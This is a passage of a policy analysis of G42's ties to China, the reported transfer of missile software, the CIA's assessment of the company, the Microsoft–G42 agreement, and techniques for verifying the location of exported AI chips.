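While G42 was distancing itself from a tiny stake in ByteDance, MGX, another Abu Dhabi company, was moving towards a much larger investment alongside ByteDance. A 2024 American law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business or have the app banned from app stores and hosting services. MGX acquired 15% of that business in the resulting deal on 22 January 2026, according to Senate Banking Democrats. ByteDance kept just under 20%. MGX is part of Sheikh Tahnoon's network, and G42 helped Mubadala establish it. In early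 2025, Lunate was considering investing up to $1 billion in MGX, according to The Circuit.

The TikTok deal needed the US government's approval and got it. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because buying ByteDance shares gives an investor an interest in a Chinese company's success, whereas MGX's money helped take an American business out of Chinese control. The law also set a public test for ByteDance's divestiture, which required the government to be satisfied that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app. ByteDance could pass it and still keep a minority share.

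G42 has never had to meet a published test of this kind. Nobody outside the talks knows whether transferring the stakes to a sister company satisfied the US government, or whether G42 would break a promise by buying shares in Chinese companies again. If the fund still has its Chinese stakes, Sheikh Tahnoon's companies could put G42 back in charge of them without buying any shares.

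## The reported transfer of missile software and the CIA's assessment of G42

The most serious public accusation against G42 is that it gave Huawei technology that China's military then used to improve its missiles. The accusation is plausible but unconfirmed, and the evidence for it is secret. Some of the best evidence that G42 has since changed is also secret. The CIA checked G42's promises against its own intelligence, but the officer who assessed the company also helped it meet Washington's demands, which makes his assessment less reassuring.

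### What the sources said about the missiles

The accusation became public on 25 October 2025, in the Financial Times' *China upgraded missiles using UAE technology, Biden spies said* (2025). It concerned the PL-15 and PL-17, long-range missiles that Chinese fighter jets fire at other aircraft. Some parts of the story had more support than others, according to two summaries, Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* and India.com's *THIS Muslim Country supplied India's biggest enemy technology* (2025):

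- Six people familiar with the intelligence, which US agencies obtained in 2022, said that technology from G42 had helped China improve its long-range air-to-air missiles.
- Two people said that the technology went to Huawei and that the missiles were the PL-15 and PL-17.
- Two people said that it included software to optimise the missiles' flight.

The two sources who named Huawei may also be the two who described the software. All six sources were describing the same body of intelligence. If that intelligence was a single intercepted message, there is only one piece of evidence for the transfer, however many officials read about it. The sources' agreement is good evidence that the intelligence existed and that people in Washington took it seriously. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wanted the government to consider suspending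 technology transfers to the UAE because of the story. But even he called G42's involvement unconfirmed in FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025).

Software could extend a missile's range by calculating a more efficient flight path. A long-range missile burns its fuel early and coasts for much of its flight, so it can go further if it climbs into thin air and loses little speed in turns. Such software also has civilian uses, and The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025) reports that G42 had expanded into aeronautics and satellites. American officials disagreed about whether G42 knew that its technology would help the Chinese military. If the software was general-purpose, G42 may well not have known.

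G42's contribution was probably an improvement to missiles that were already very good. A former senior CIA expert said that China spent the 2010s building missiles, including these two, that outranged their American equivalents, and G42 was founded only in 2018. US officials still believed that the technology would give Chinese pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan. The Week also linked the story to Pakistan's claim that it shot down an Indian warplane with a PL-15 in May 2025. But the missile that India recovered was a PL-15E, the export version, and there is no public evidence that it contained anything from G42.

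G42 rejected what it called "false and defamatory allegations" from "sources with questionable motive and intent". Neither The Week nor India.com quoted a reply from the Emirati government. G42 had a point about motive, because the story appeared while officials were arguing over its access to chips. Earlier that month the US had approved its first large chip exports to the UAE under a new agreement, reportedly with none for G42, and some officials wanted to deny the company any direct access, according to Middle East Eye. Opponents of the sales had good reason to talk to a journalist. That doesn't make the intelligence false, though, and G42 didn't specify in its quoted denial which part of the story is wrong.

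### Whose technology it was

Accounts differ on whether the technology was American. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee claim in their report that intelligence officials "reportedly caught the firm providing U.S. technology" that improved China's missiles. The Financial Times headline refers to "UAE technology", and India.com's summary describes it as G42's own. The staff relied on press reports, so "U.S." looks like a mistake unless they had another source.

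Whether the software was American or G42's own matters legally. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so anyone passing it American software covered by export rules would normally have needed a licence from BIS. If G42 wrote the software itself, American law might not have applied, although the rules can cover foreign products that contain enough American technology. According to Middle East Eye, the UAE may not have broken any laws, which fits better with G42 having written the software.

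The conditions on G42's chip licences exist to protect American technology. Unless they also restrict what G42 does with software it writes itself, G42 could in future share that software with a Chinese company and still comply with them.

### What the report implies about the pledges

The transfer, if it happened, took place in 2022 or earlier, so it can't have broken Xiao's first pledge, which he made in December 2023. It is less consistent with G42's claim in January 2024 that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners. G42 also "categorically" denied links to the Chinese government and its military industry, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). But both claims could still be true, because US agencies may have learned in 2022 about a transfer that happened a year or two earlier, and a company can supply Huawei without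 any direct link to the Chinese military.

If the report is right, though, it is an example of know-how being transferred without leaving evidence in records of servers and shareholdings. A complete list of G42's equipment and investments in 2022 would have shown its dealings with Huawei but not the software transfer.

Dropping Huawei as a supplier probably makes another transfer less likely, because engineers who no longer work together have fewer reasons to swap software, but it can't rule one out.

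### How the CIA came to assess G42

When the missile intelligence arrived, American agencies already had other worries about the UAE, including a suspected Chinese military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. "Intel was flashing red," a former official told the Financial Times. Officials argued over whether to offer the UAE closer cooperation on AI if it reduced its technology ties with China. The Week reports that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned senior Emiratis that it was "one strike and you're out".

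The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E*, published on 19 July 2026, gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Belarusian news site Nasha Niva summarised it at length in *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*. In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon that he had to choose between American and Chinese technology. When the sheikh visited the United States in June, officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners. He agreed. If anyone carried out the audit, its findings have not become public.

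After another trip to Abu Dhabi, Estevez concluded that G42 was keeping its commitments. Others in the administration doubted it, and the White House asked the CIA to find out.

The CIA may have been late to gather intelligence on the UAE. In 2019 three former CIA officials told Reuters, in a story carried by Pakistan's Daily Times, that the agency did not spy on the UAE's government. Critics considered this a dangerous blind spot. By November 2023 the agency had produced a classified report on Xiao, according to the New York Times story that Gordon summarised.

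William Burns, the CIA's director, gave the job to Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades at the agency. Gannon became the CIA's station chief in Abu Dhabi, with a post at the American embassy as cover. He examined G42's leadership, technology partnerships and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. He also got to know Sheikh Tahnoon, who shared his interest in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and met Xiao many times. Xiao assured him that Americans would have access to G42's data centres and employees so they could check that the company had broken with China.

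For more than six months Gannon also advised Sheikh Tahnoon on what G42 had to do to get American technology. When CIA spying turned up facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon gave Xiao or Emirati officials what NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* calls "quiet hints". The problems soon disappeared, and Gannon flew to Washington to brief Raimondo and other senior officials.

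One result was a new figure of $150 million for the Huawei equipment that G42 got rid of. Nasha Niva reports this as fact, but Gamie (2026), in *Deep diplomacy*, attributes the number to a presentation by G42. It is less than a tenth of the $1.7 billion to $2 billion that a G42 representative gave CSIS. Both could be right, since the CSIS figure covered all Chinese hardware, and G42 may have removed more after the presentation or valued the equipment differently. But G42 supplied both numbers, and the gap between them is a good reason not to rely on either.

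### An examiner who was also an adviser

Gannon's assessment deserves some weight because he could compare Xiao's promises with information that G42 didn't know he had, while the CSIS researchers saw what G42 chose to show them. Gannon found contradictions, so some of what Xiao was promising Americans was wrong at the time, whether or not Xiao knew it.

Sharing those contradictions with G42 made them much less useful as a test. If a problem disappeared after a hint, G42 might have fixed it or hidden it better. The CIA could tell which only if it had another source that G42 didn't suspect, and every hint gave G42 a better idea of what American spies could see. Rules generally stop financial auditors from auditing accounts they helped prepare. Gannon was in a comparable position by the time he briefed Raimondo, since a bad report on G42 would also have reflected badly on his own advice.

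Washington's use of Gannon made this worse. Intelligence agencies normally separate the officers who collect information from the analysts who judge it, partly because officers can grow close to the people they deal with. According to Nasha Niva, supporters of the UAE on the National Security Council generally distrusted the CIA's analysts, and they asked Gannon for his personal opinion and gave him messages to pass to Sheikh Tahnoon. In June 2024 he flew to Washington with the sheikh on the Emirati royal family's Boeing 787. He then joined a meeting at the sheikh's estate in Virginia, where Xiao argued that the US would endanger its lead over Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek if it didn't work with G42.

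Some current and former officials thought Gannon had come to identify with the Emiratis, according to Gamie, whose article is strongly critical of the UAE. Gannon retired in the summer of 2025. His biography at the Middle East Institute describes him as an adviser in private intelligence and a member of the US-UAE Business Council. Gamie adds that Gannon arranges meetings between American executives and Emirati security officials and has sought G42 as a client. This work gives him a reason to defend his earlier assessment of G42, though there is no public evidence that he had it in mind while he was assessing the company.

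In Gannon's defence, the White House wanted G42 to change, and it is hard to get a company to fix a problem without telling it what the problem is. The hints were probably a better way to get Huawei equipment out of G42's systems than silent spying would have been. But they were a poor way to find out whether G42 could be trusted, because the company was correcting things the Americans had already caught. Gannon's account is therefore decent evidence that G42 dealt with the problems Washington raised in 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence about anything the CIA had missed.

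### Helberg's testimony

The clearest official statement that the ties are gone came from Jacob Helberg of the State Department, who told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February 2026 that they had been severed "to the best of his knowledge". The hearing was titled "Advancing National Security through Commercial Diplomacy" (Congressional Record, 2026). The "assessment" he described was about the UAE government. MEXC quotes him as saying that the government had corrected American concerns "when they were presented".

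That last phrase fits the pattern of the Gannon mission, in which Washington found a problem and the Emiratis corrected it. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026), an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, quotes Helberg saying elsewhere in the hearing that when the US raises concerns about "various transactions involving China, the UAE has worked to address those concerns". He added that Washington has such worries about the vast majority of its partners, including Canada. So concerns about Emirati dealings with China were apparently still coming up, though he didn't connect them to G42.

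Helberg was there partly to defend a policy. He told the committee that "we want to export AI chips", praised the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US and welcomed G42's plan to let American officials monitor its chips. An under secretary in his position would be unlikely to volunteer doubts. The best reason to believe him is that he would be taking a real risk if he told Congress the ties were severed while his own department's files showed otherwise. But he qualified the claim with "to the best of his knowledge", which reduces that risk considerably.

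### What secret intelligence can establish for the public

Spying can more easily prove that a transfer happened than that none did. One intercepted file could show that G42 gave software to Huawei, but a lack of such evidence shows only that American agencies haven't noticed another transfer, and G42 had months of hints about where they were looking. Even an honest official with full access could say little more about know-how than Helberg did.

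Within a month of the Financial Times story, the Commerce Department approved a large shipment of Nvidia chips for G42. Officials who could read the original intelligence evidently didn't consider it disqualifying. They may have thought it was weak or out of date, or they may have believed it but decided that the UAE's investment and friendship mattered more.

A short declassified assessment would help more than another leak. The US government published one in 2021 on the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi without revealing its secret sources. A similar assessment of G42 could state when the transfer took place, whether the software was American, how confident the agencies are, and whether they have seen any later dealings with Huawei. According to Gamie, neither the CIA nor the Director of National Intelligence had commented specifically on the Gannon story as of 22 July 2026.

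Failing that, members of Congress, some of whom can read classified files, could question G42 on the public's behalf. Staff of the House committee on China tried to meet the company after the Microsoft deal, but the Emirati ambassador "personally intervened" to stop them, according to a congressional spokesperson quoted in The Hindu's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. Xiao had promised Gannon that Americans could come and check, but the promise evidently didn't cover this committee, which had accused G42 most publicly.

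## The Microsoft agreement of 2024

G42's contract with Microsoft is the strongest commitment it has publicly acknowledged, because Microsoft can inspect how G42 uses Microsoft's technology and penalise it for breaking the terms. But Microsoft is also G42's shareholder, supplier and customer. The two companies have kept the text of the contract secret, and neither appears to have published the result of an audit.

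### What the companies announced

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also gave G42 permission to sell Microsoft services that run on powerful AI chips, according to *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald.

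G42 executives told CSIS that they wanted a partnership and weren't initially looking for Microsoft's money. If so, G42 probably accepted the security terms to get American technology, and losing that technology would hurt it more than losing an investor.

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement sets out the terms. Its name is misleading because the only parties are Microsoft and G42, which drafted it in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Each company must give security assurances to its own government, but the governments signed no agreement with each other about the technology, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today.

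There are conflicting accounts of Washington's role in the deal. The New York Times reported that the Biden administration had largely orchestrated it, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said officials had been "extensively briefed" on it. A month later, a senior official said the White House "does not vet the contractual terms of particular transactions", according to *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024). The Commerce Department said its authority was limited to export controls. A Republican congressional aide complained that Commerce called the deal purely commercial while Microsoft called it Raimondo's brainchild.

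Both descriptions could be accurate, since Raimondo could have pushed for the deal without legal power over its terms. Smith told Reuters that the provisions for her approval were "informal" and that "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". This informal veto gave the US government real influence while Raimondo was in office, but she left in January 2025, and her successor did not automatically inherit it.

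### The reported terms

In November 2025 Microsoft listed the subjects the agreement covers, including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and "know your customer" checks, which verify customers' identities. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a similar list. The more specific terms are known from what Microsoft executives and others told journalists in April and May 2024.

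The New York Times story describes the term on Chinese equipment once as stripping out Chinese gear and once as ceasing to use Huawei telecoms equipment. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) mentions only Huawei. Using a server from another Chinese maker would break the broader version of the term but not the narrower one, so even a full list of what G42 removed wouldn't show whether it had kept its contract.

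The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) reports that Microsoft had pledged to wind down G42's investments in China. This is odd, because Xiao had said two months before the deal that G42 had already sold them. If the pledge is in the contract, its wording might show whether handing the fund to Lunate was enough to fulfill it.

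Microsoft may audit G42's use of Microsoft technology, which is much narrower than a right to audit G42 as a whole. Under the reported wording, Microsoft couldn't demand to see a G42 computing cluster that used no Microsoft products. Neither company has said how often Microsoft may inspect, how much notice it must give or whether it must use an independent auditor.

G42 has to find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. The reported ban doesn't clearly cover running a model that is already trained, so a Chinese firm might be able to rent G42's computers to serve its own customers. Nobody has said how the contract defines a Chinese firm, and a subsidiary registered in Dubai or Singapore could be hard to classify.

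G42 may not use the technology for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. The surveillance ban looks especially hard to apply to a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and whose subsidiary Presight analyses data for governments. Searching camera footage for a face is presumably surveillance, but looking for patterns in travel records might not be. The phrase "other governments" also seems to exclude the UAE's own government.

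The agreement requires G42 to follow US regulations as they change, Microsoft executives told Reuters. This makes the agreement more durable, because Microsoft doesn't have to renegotiate it each time the US government tightens its rules. But if the government relaxes those rules, G42's obligations under this term relax too.

These terms may not be current. Microsoft's November 2025 account says that the company adapted the agreement after feedback from members of Congress, but nobody has published the changes. The companies always expected a second phase, in which Microsoft might transfer chips and model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model responds. Raimondo said that the April agreement authorised neither. Smith said in May 2024 that the companies still had to work out how to protect the weights, which at the time nobody could encrypt while a model was running. One idea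 was a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre with restricted entry. Microsoft's November 2025 account doesn't mention a second phase.

The length of the agreement is also secret, and so is what happens to G42's obligations if Microsoft sells its shares. These may be the most important gaps, because the commitment is meant to outlast changes of policy.

### How Microsoft could enforce it

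One worry in the New York Times story was that G42 might sell Microsoft's AI services to companies that China had set up in the region. In a hypothetical case, a Dubai company with a hidden Chinese parent might rent computing time through G42's subsidiary Core42 and train a model on Microsoft's platform.

G42 should catch the customer when it signs up. If it doesn't, Microsoft might notice, because it can see how much computing each account uses. Microsoft could then use its audit right to ask for G42's file on the customer. If the file showed a breach, Microsoft could impose a financial penalty, although neither company has said how large. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft could take the claim to private arbitration in London.

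Because disputes go to arbitration in London, Microsoft would not have to sue G42, which is chaired by the UAE president's brother, in an Emirati court. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seize G42's assets in many countries. It would first have to win the arbitration and then ask the courts in those countries to enforce the award. Most countries, including the UAE, have signed a 1958 treaty that generally requires their courts to enforce such awards.

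London arbitration hearings are also normally private and the awards confidential, so Microsoft could prove a serious breach and collect a penalty without the public hearing about it. The US government isn't a party to the contract, so it presumably couldn't bring a claim itself. It is also unclear whether Microsoft must tell Washington about a breach. The duty to notify BIS that CSIS found in G42's documents was a condition of export licences, which are separate from the contract.

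Microsoft's quickest sanction would be to withdraw its services. It could suspend G42's Azure accounts, stop supplying AI models or end G42's right to resell its products. G42's data platform runs on Azure, so the effect would be immediate. Microsoft officials told CSIS that the cost of switching clouds could "lock" the UAE into American technology. The CSIS researchers were sceptical, noting that the AI company Anthropic uses several cloud providers and that G42 designs its services to run on different makers' chips. G42 could probably leave Azure if it had time to prepare, so the threat is a better deterrent to a sudden breach than to a gradual move back to Chinese suppliers.

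### Microsoft's chip licences

Microsoft also has export licences for the AI chips in its own UAE data centres, and the US government enforces those directly. BIS approved the first reported licence in September 2024, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), for a facility that Microsoft operates. The licence requires Microsoft to keep out anyone on the Entity List and personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The restriction covers people physically in China, the Chinese government and staff of any organisation with its headquarters there. Microsoft also can't let people from those countries use the chips to train models.

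These conditions are more precise than anything reported about the contract, but they might still not cover a Chinese-owned company headquartered in Dubai. Like the contract, they don't clearly stop a Chinese customer outside China from running a finished model.

Microsoft has published how much computing power its licences cover. Licences from the Biden administration allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, an older model that Microsoft uses as a yardstick. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, as newer GB300 chips. Fortune (2025) reported this as more than 60,000 chips, but the physical number is much smaller because each GB300 has the computing power of several A100s.

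The two approvals total 81,900 A100s, nearly four times what Microsoft had before. At roughly three A100s to one H100, that is about 27,000 H100s. The three data centres that G42 was building for Microsoft in late 2024 had room for nearly 100,000. By late 2025, Microsoft had permission for only about a quarter of the chips it had planned space for, which gave it a strong reason to stay on good terms with BIS.

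### Can Microsoft police its own partner?

Microsoft has some advantages as an inspector. It operates the platform, it employs people who understand the equipment, and it has a seat on G42's board. If the US government caught it covering up a transfer of technology to China, Microsoft could lose its export licences and much of its standing with the government, which buys a lot of its software.

Microsoft's view of what G42 does is still limited. Core42 has added encryption on top of Azure to keep Emirati government and health data private. G42 told CSIS that a foreign government could obtain this data under its own laws but couldn't read it. If the encryption works as G42 described, Microsoft probably can't read the data either. It could see that a government agency was using a lot of computing power but might not be able to tell whether the work was surveillance. Microsoft's own security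 has also been criticised. A month before the deal, a US review board sharply faulted the company over a hack in which Chinese attackers had reached senior officials' data.

The bigger problem is that Microsoft makes money when G42 grows. Axios reported that Microsoft would get much of its $1.5 billion back as G42 paid for Azure. *Microsoft's G42 deal puts UAE in America's AI tent* (2024), a Reuters commentary reprinted in the Financial Express, added that Microsoft would get to sell G42 a set proportion of cloud capacity. G42 executives expected the company's health business, which had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by late 2024, to be a large customer for Microsoft's new data centres. Microsoft is also relying on G42 to finance and build data centres in poorer countries, starting with Kenya.

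Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, about ten times what it paid for its stake in G42. More than $10 billion of that is for data centres and other infrastructure, which would be hard to move if relations with G42 broke down. Microsoft has also spoken up for its partner by presenting its own 2025 licences as a step towards chips for Emirati buyers, as reported in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

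Microsoft would therefore probably act on a flagrant breach, such as a Chinese AI lab training models on its chips, because the scandal would hurt it more than losing G42's business. It has much less reason to investigate a customer with unclear ownership or an Emirati agency whose work looks a little like surveillance. G42 has its own reasons to want lenient checks. One of its executives told CSIS that compliance had made its costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors.

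G42 hopes to expand beyond the Microsoft deal, with other partners if necessary. If it does, Microsoft's oversight will also cover a shrinking part of the company. G42 has since received American approval to buy its own advanced chips. Under the reported terms, Microsoft has no right to audit G42's use of those chips if they run no Microsoft products, though the secret text may be broader.

In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, warned that American technology could reach the Chinese Communist Party through the partnership and requested an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024). Microsoft executives defended the deal to CSIS by arguing that Chinese companies would have supplied the UAE's AI infrastructure if Microsoft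 hadn't. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the Select Committee, also supported the deal and argued that the US should welcome countries that choose its side.

The executives were probably right that shutting G42 out would have sent some business to Huawei. But by CSIS's own account, China couldn't make enough good AI chips to meet G42's ambitions, so Abu Dhabi's alternative was worse than the executives implied. That gave American negotiators room to ask for more, including published terms or an independent auditor. In their reply, the executives made a good argument for a deal but didn't address whether Microsoft should enforce it.

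### What Microsoft has disclosed since

Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it had built "a strong compliance infrastructure" for the agreement, based on industry practice and auditing standards. It didn't say whether it had audited G42, how many customers G42 had turned away or whether anyone had broken the terms. Albergotti reported on the contractors' security tests, which CSIS described as audits. But G42 commissioned those tests, and they didn't check whether it had kept its promises to Microsoft.

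The partnership has grown since then. In September 2026 Microsoft said it would spend more than $10 billion in four Gulf countries by 2030, despite the war with Iran and attacks on Amazon's data centres in the region. Only about $2 billion of this was new, because Microsoft had already pledged $7.9 billion to the UAE (Constantin, *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030*, 2026). Smith, who was still on G42's board, told Reuters that Microsoft was strengthening its partnership with the company (Geo News, *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience*, 2026) but didn't plan to buy stakes in its Saudi and Qatari counterparts. He wouldn't break the spending down by country or project, partly for security reasons. Microsoft also didn't say how far it had got with plans to take some 200 megawatts of capacity at one of G42's Abu Dhabi sites (Constantin, 2026).

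Security is a fair reason to withhold the location of a data centre, but Microsoft could still publish the number of audits, rejected customers and breaches for G42 each year without naming anyone. It already reports how many requests for customer data it receives from police forces and how often it refuses.

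## Monitoring of American chips inside G42's data centres

G42 keeps its controlled American chips in a secured computing environment that the US government treats as already working. Its plan to show Americans where those chips are and who uses them had probably got no further than a pilot by the summer of 2026. Current methods can show fairly reliably that a chip isn't in China, but they are much less reliable for showing who is using it. Most of the evidence about users comes from G42's own records.

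### The Regulated Technology Environment

In February 2026 G42 described its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) as a secure computing framework developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. It combines locks, login limits, staff screening, constant logging and barriers between controlled chips and other equipment. Semafor reported in October 2025 that G42 encrypts the computing part of its data centres to an American government standard, FIPS 140-2, and keeps it physically apart from the cameras and cooling. G42 also screens customers, workers and visitors, and doesn't let Chinese nationals work at the sites. It records computing loads so that its staff can spot a change that might mean a customer is building a model large enough to worry national security officials.

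These are sensible precautions, but the standards are weaker evidence of security than they sound. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of hundreds of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and each organisation selects the ones that fit its risks. G42 said its controls align with US standards "including NIST SP 800-53 principles", but didn't say which measures it had selected or who had tested them. American cloud companies that sell to federal agencies normally need an independent assessor to test their controls. FIPS 140-2 covers only the hardware and software that encrypt data, and it has four levels of strictness. Semafor called G42's encryption "military-level" but didn't say which level it meets.

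The ban on Chinese nationals may have gaps too. Semafor described it as applying to people who work at the data centres, which could leave out engineers who manage the servers remotely. The ban also wouldn't stop Chinese intelligence from recruiting an employee of another nationality.

The best outside evidence that the RTE is more than a plan is a State Department statement made after a meeting between the US and UAE governments on 26 March 2026. The department acknowledged G42's progress in building its "already operational" environment, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It presumably meant an environment with older chips, because the advanced chips that the US had newly approved reached the UAE only in May, according to *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026), an article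 by the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington.

G42 calls the RTE a "gold standard", but company representatives told the CSIS researchers who toured a data centre in late 2024 that the controls there matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this, but they doubted whether commercial-grade security would be enough against hackers working for a state.

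G42 also markets the RTE to government clients. In The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation*, a Core42 executive described it as a "sovereign wrapper" that helps these clients keep control of data on public clouds such as Azure. Semafor traced G42's security work to Emirati unease about the Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data US companies hold abroad. The encryption that keeps Emirati data from foreign governments would also limit what Washington could learn about a customer's work.

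### The Common Operating Picture

On 23 February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a framework that includes a Common Operating Picture. This would continuously show where G42's American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also said it intended to track computing use with cryptography. It hopes other members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, will copy the design.

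Jacob Helberg of the State Department praised the plan in his House testimony the next day. Combs quotes him as calling it "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis". He said G42 had "agreed to build" a system that could give American policymakers total transparency about improper access to its clusters. The UAE Embassy's website also quotes him as telling the hearing that G42 had taken voluntary steps to create a platform that would track every token. Helberg was describing what G42 had promised a day earlier, rather than a system he had seen working.

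Later descriptions of the COP conflict. The State Department said in its statement on the March meeting that G42 and its US partners were "exploring" one. On 1 July, Almheiri wrote that it "gives" US partners continuous, verifiable visibility. A text on the embassy's website that mentions the July rule change says that G42 "is piloting" the system. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), first published in August, described G42's framework as "under development".

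"Piloting" is probably the most accurate word. Almheiri seems to use the present tense for what the finished system should do, since the embassy she works for was still calling it a pilot. No US agency appears to have confirmed receiving data from the COP, and G42 doesn't seem to have published any results or a completion date. The name is also confusing because G42 had used the phrase before, apparently to mean only a shared understanding. In November 2025, three months before it announced the system, G42 wrote that its chip licence built on "a common operating picture" developed by the US and the UAE.

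It is also unclear which chips the system covers. The embassy refers to American chips "deployed in the UAE", which would include those in Microsoft's own data centres. Helberg spoke of clusters "used and owned by G42", and G42 referred to chips within its own environment. These two narrower descriptions are more believable, because G42 can't easily install monitoring on machines that belong to Microsoft or Oracle.

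"Token" is ambiguous as well. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, so G42 may mean that it will count the text going through each model, which would show how much a customer used it. In computer security, a token is a digital pass that lets a user or program do something, so G42 may instead mean that every job will carry a signed pass showing which account had permission to run it. If a customer rents whole servers and runs its own software on them, G42 couldn't count the text unless that software reported it.

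### How a chip proves its identity

Any monitoring system has to know which chip it is dealing with. Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key for this purpose, and the check, called attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. The checker sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip uses its key to sign the number, usually along with a report on its firmware.
3. The checker tests the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is new each time, an old reply won't pass.

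A correct reply proves that something holding the chip's key answered just now, but it doesn't prove where the answer came from. Nvidia's attestation service checks a chip's firmware and security settings but not its location, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a November paper on preventing chip smuggling.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to a chip could also extract its key. A computer in Abu Dhabi could then respond in place of a chip in China. They propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks, which are harder to copy. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but G42 has approval for tens of thousands of chips.

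### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Satellite positioning works badly for locating chips, because the signals often can't get through data-centre walls and people can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, favours timing the chip's reply instead. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back.

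The method relies on the speed of light. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a landmark server in Abu Dhabi gets a correct reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away.

The nearest part of China is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds. If the key is still in the chip and the server is where it should be, a 10-millisecond reply rules out China, but not Riyadh or much of southern Iran. A 2-millisecond reply would put the chip within 200 km of the server, which excludes Riyadh and Doha but doesn't identify the building.

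These distances are maximums. The chip will usually be much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online post, uses a practical figure of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times as long as light takes in fibre. At that rate, a 10-millisecond reply would come from about 170 km away. That is a reasonable estimate, but the reply proves only that the chip is within 1,000 km.

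Adding landmark servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because the chip has to lie inside every server's circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that greater accuracy could be especially useful near a border with a country under export controls.

An operator can easily delay a chip's reply to a landmark server, but this only makes the chip look further away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private cables could make a chip look closer than it is if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds. They also warn that anyone who controls a landmark server can fake the timings. Timings from a server that G42 runs in its own building would therefore be poor evidence, while those from one at an American embassy would be much better.

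Much of the technology exists. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia described the software, then still in development, as an optional service for data-centre operators to monitor their own chips. Avellar and Grunewald expect the location feature to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that G42 has permission to buy. G42 could build the COP on this software, though neither company seems to have said that it will.

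Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. But a delay check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it would miss a chip that disappeared between the airport and the data centre.

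### Working out what the chips are doing

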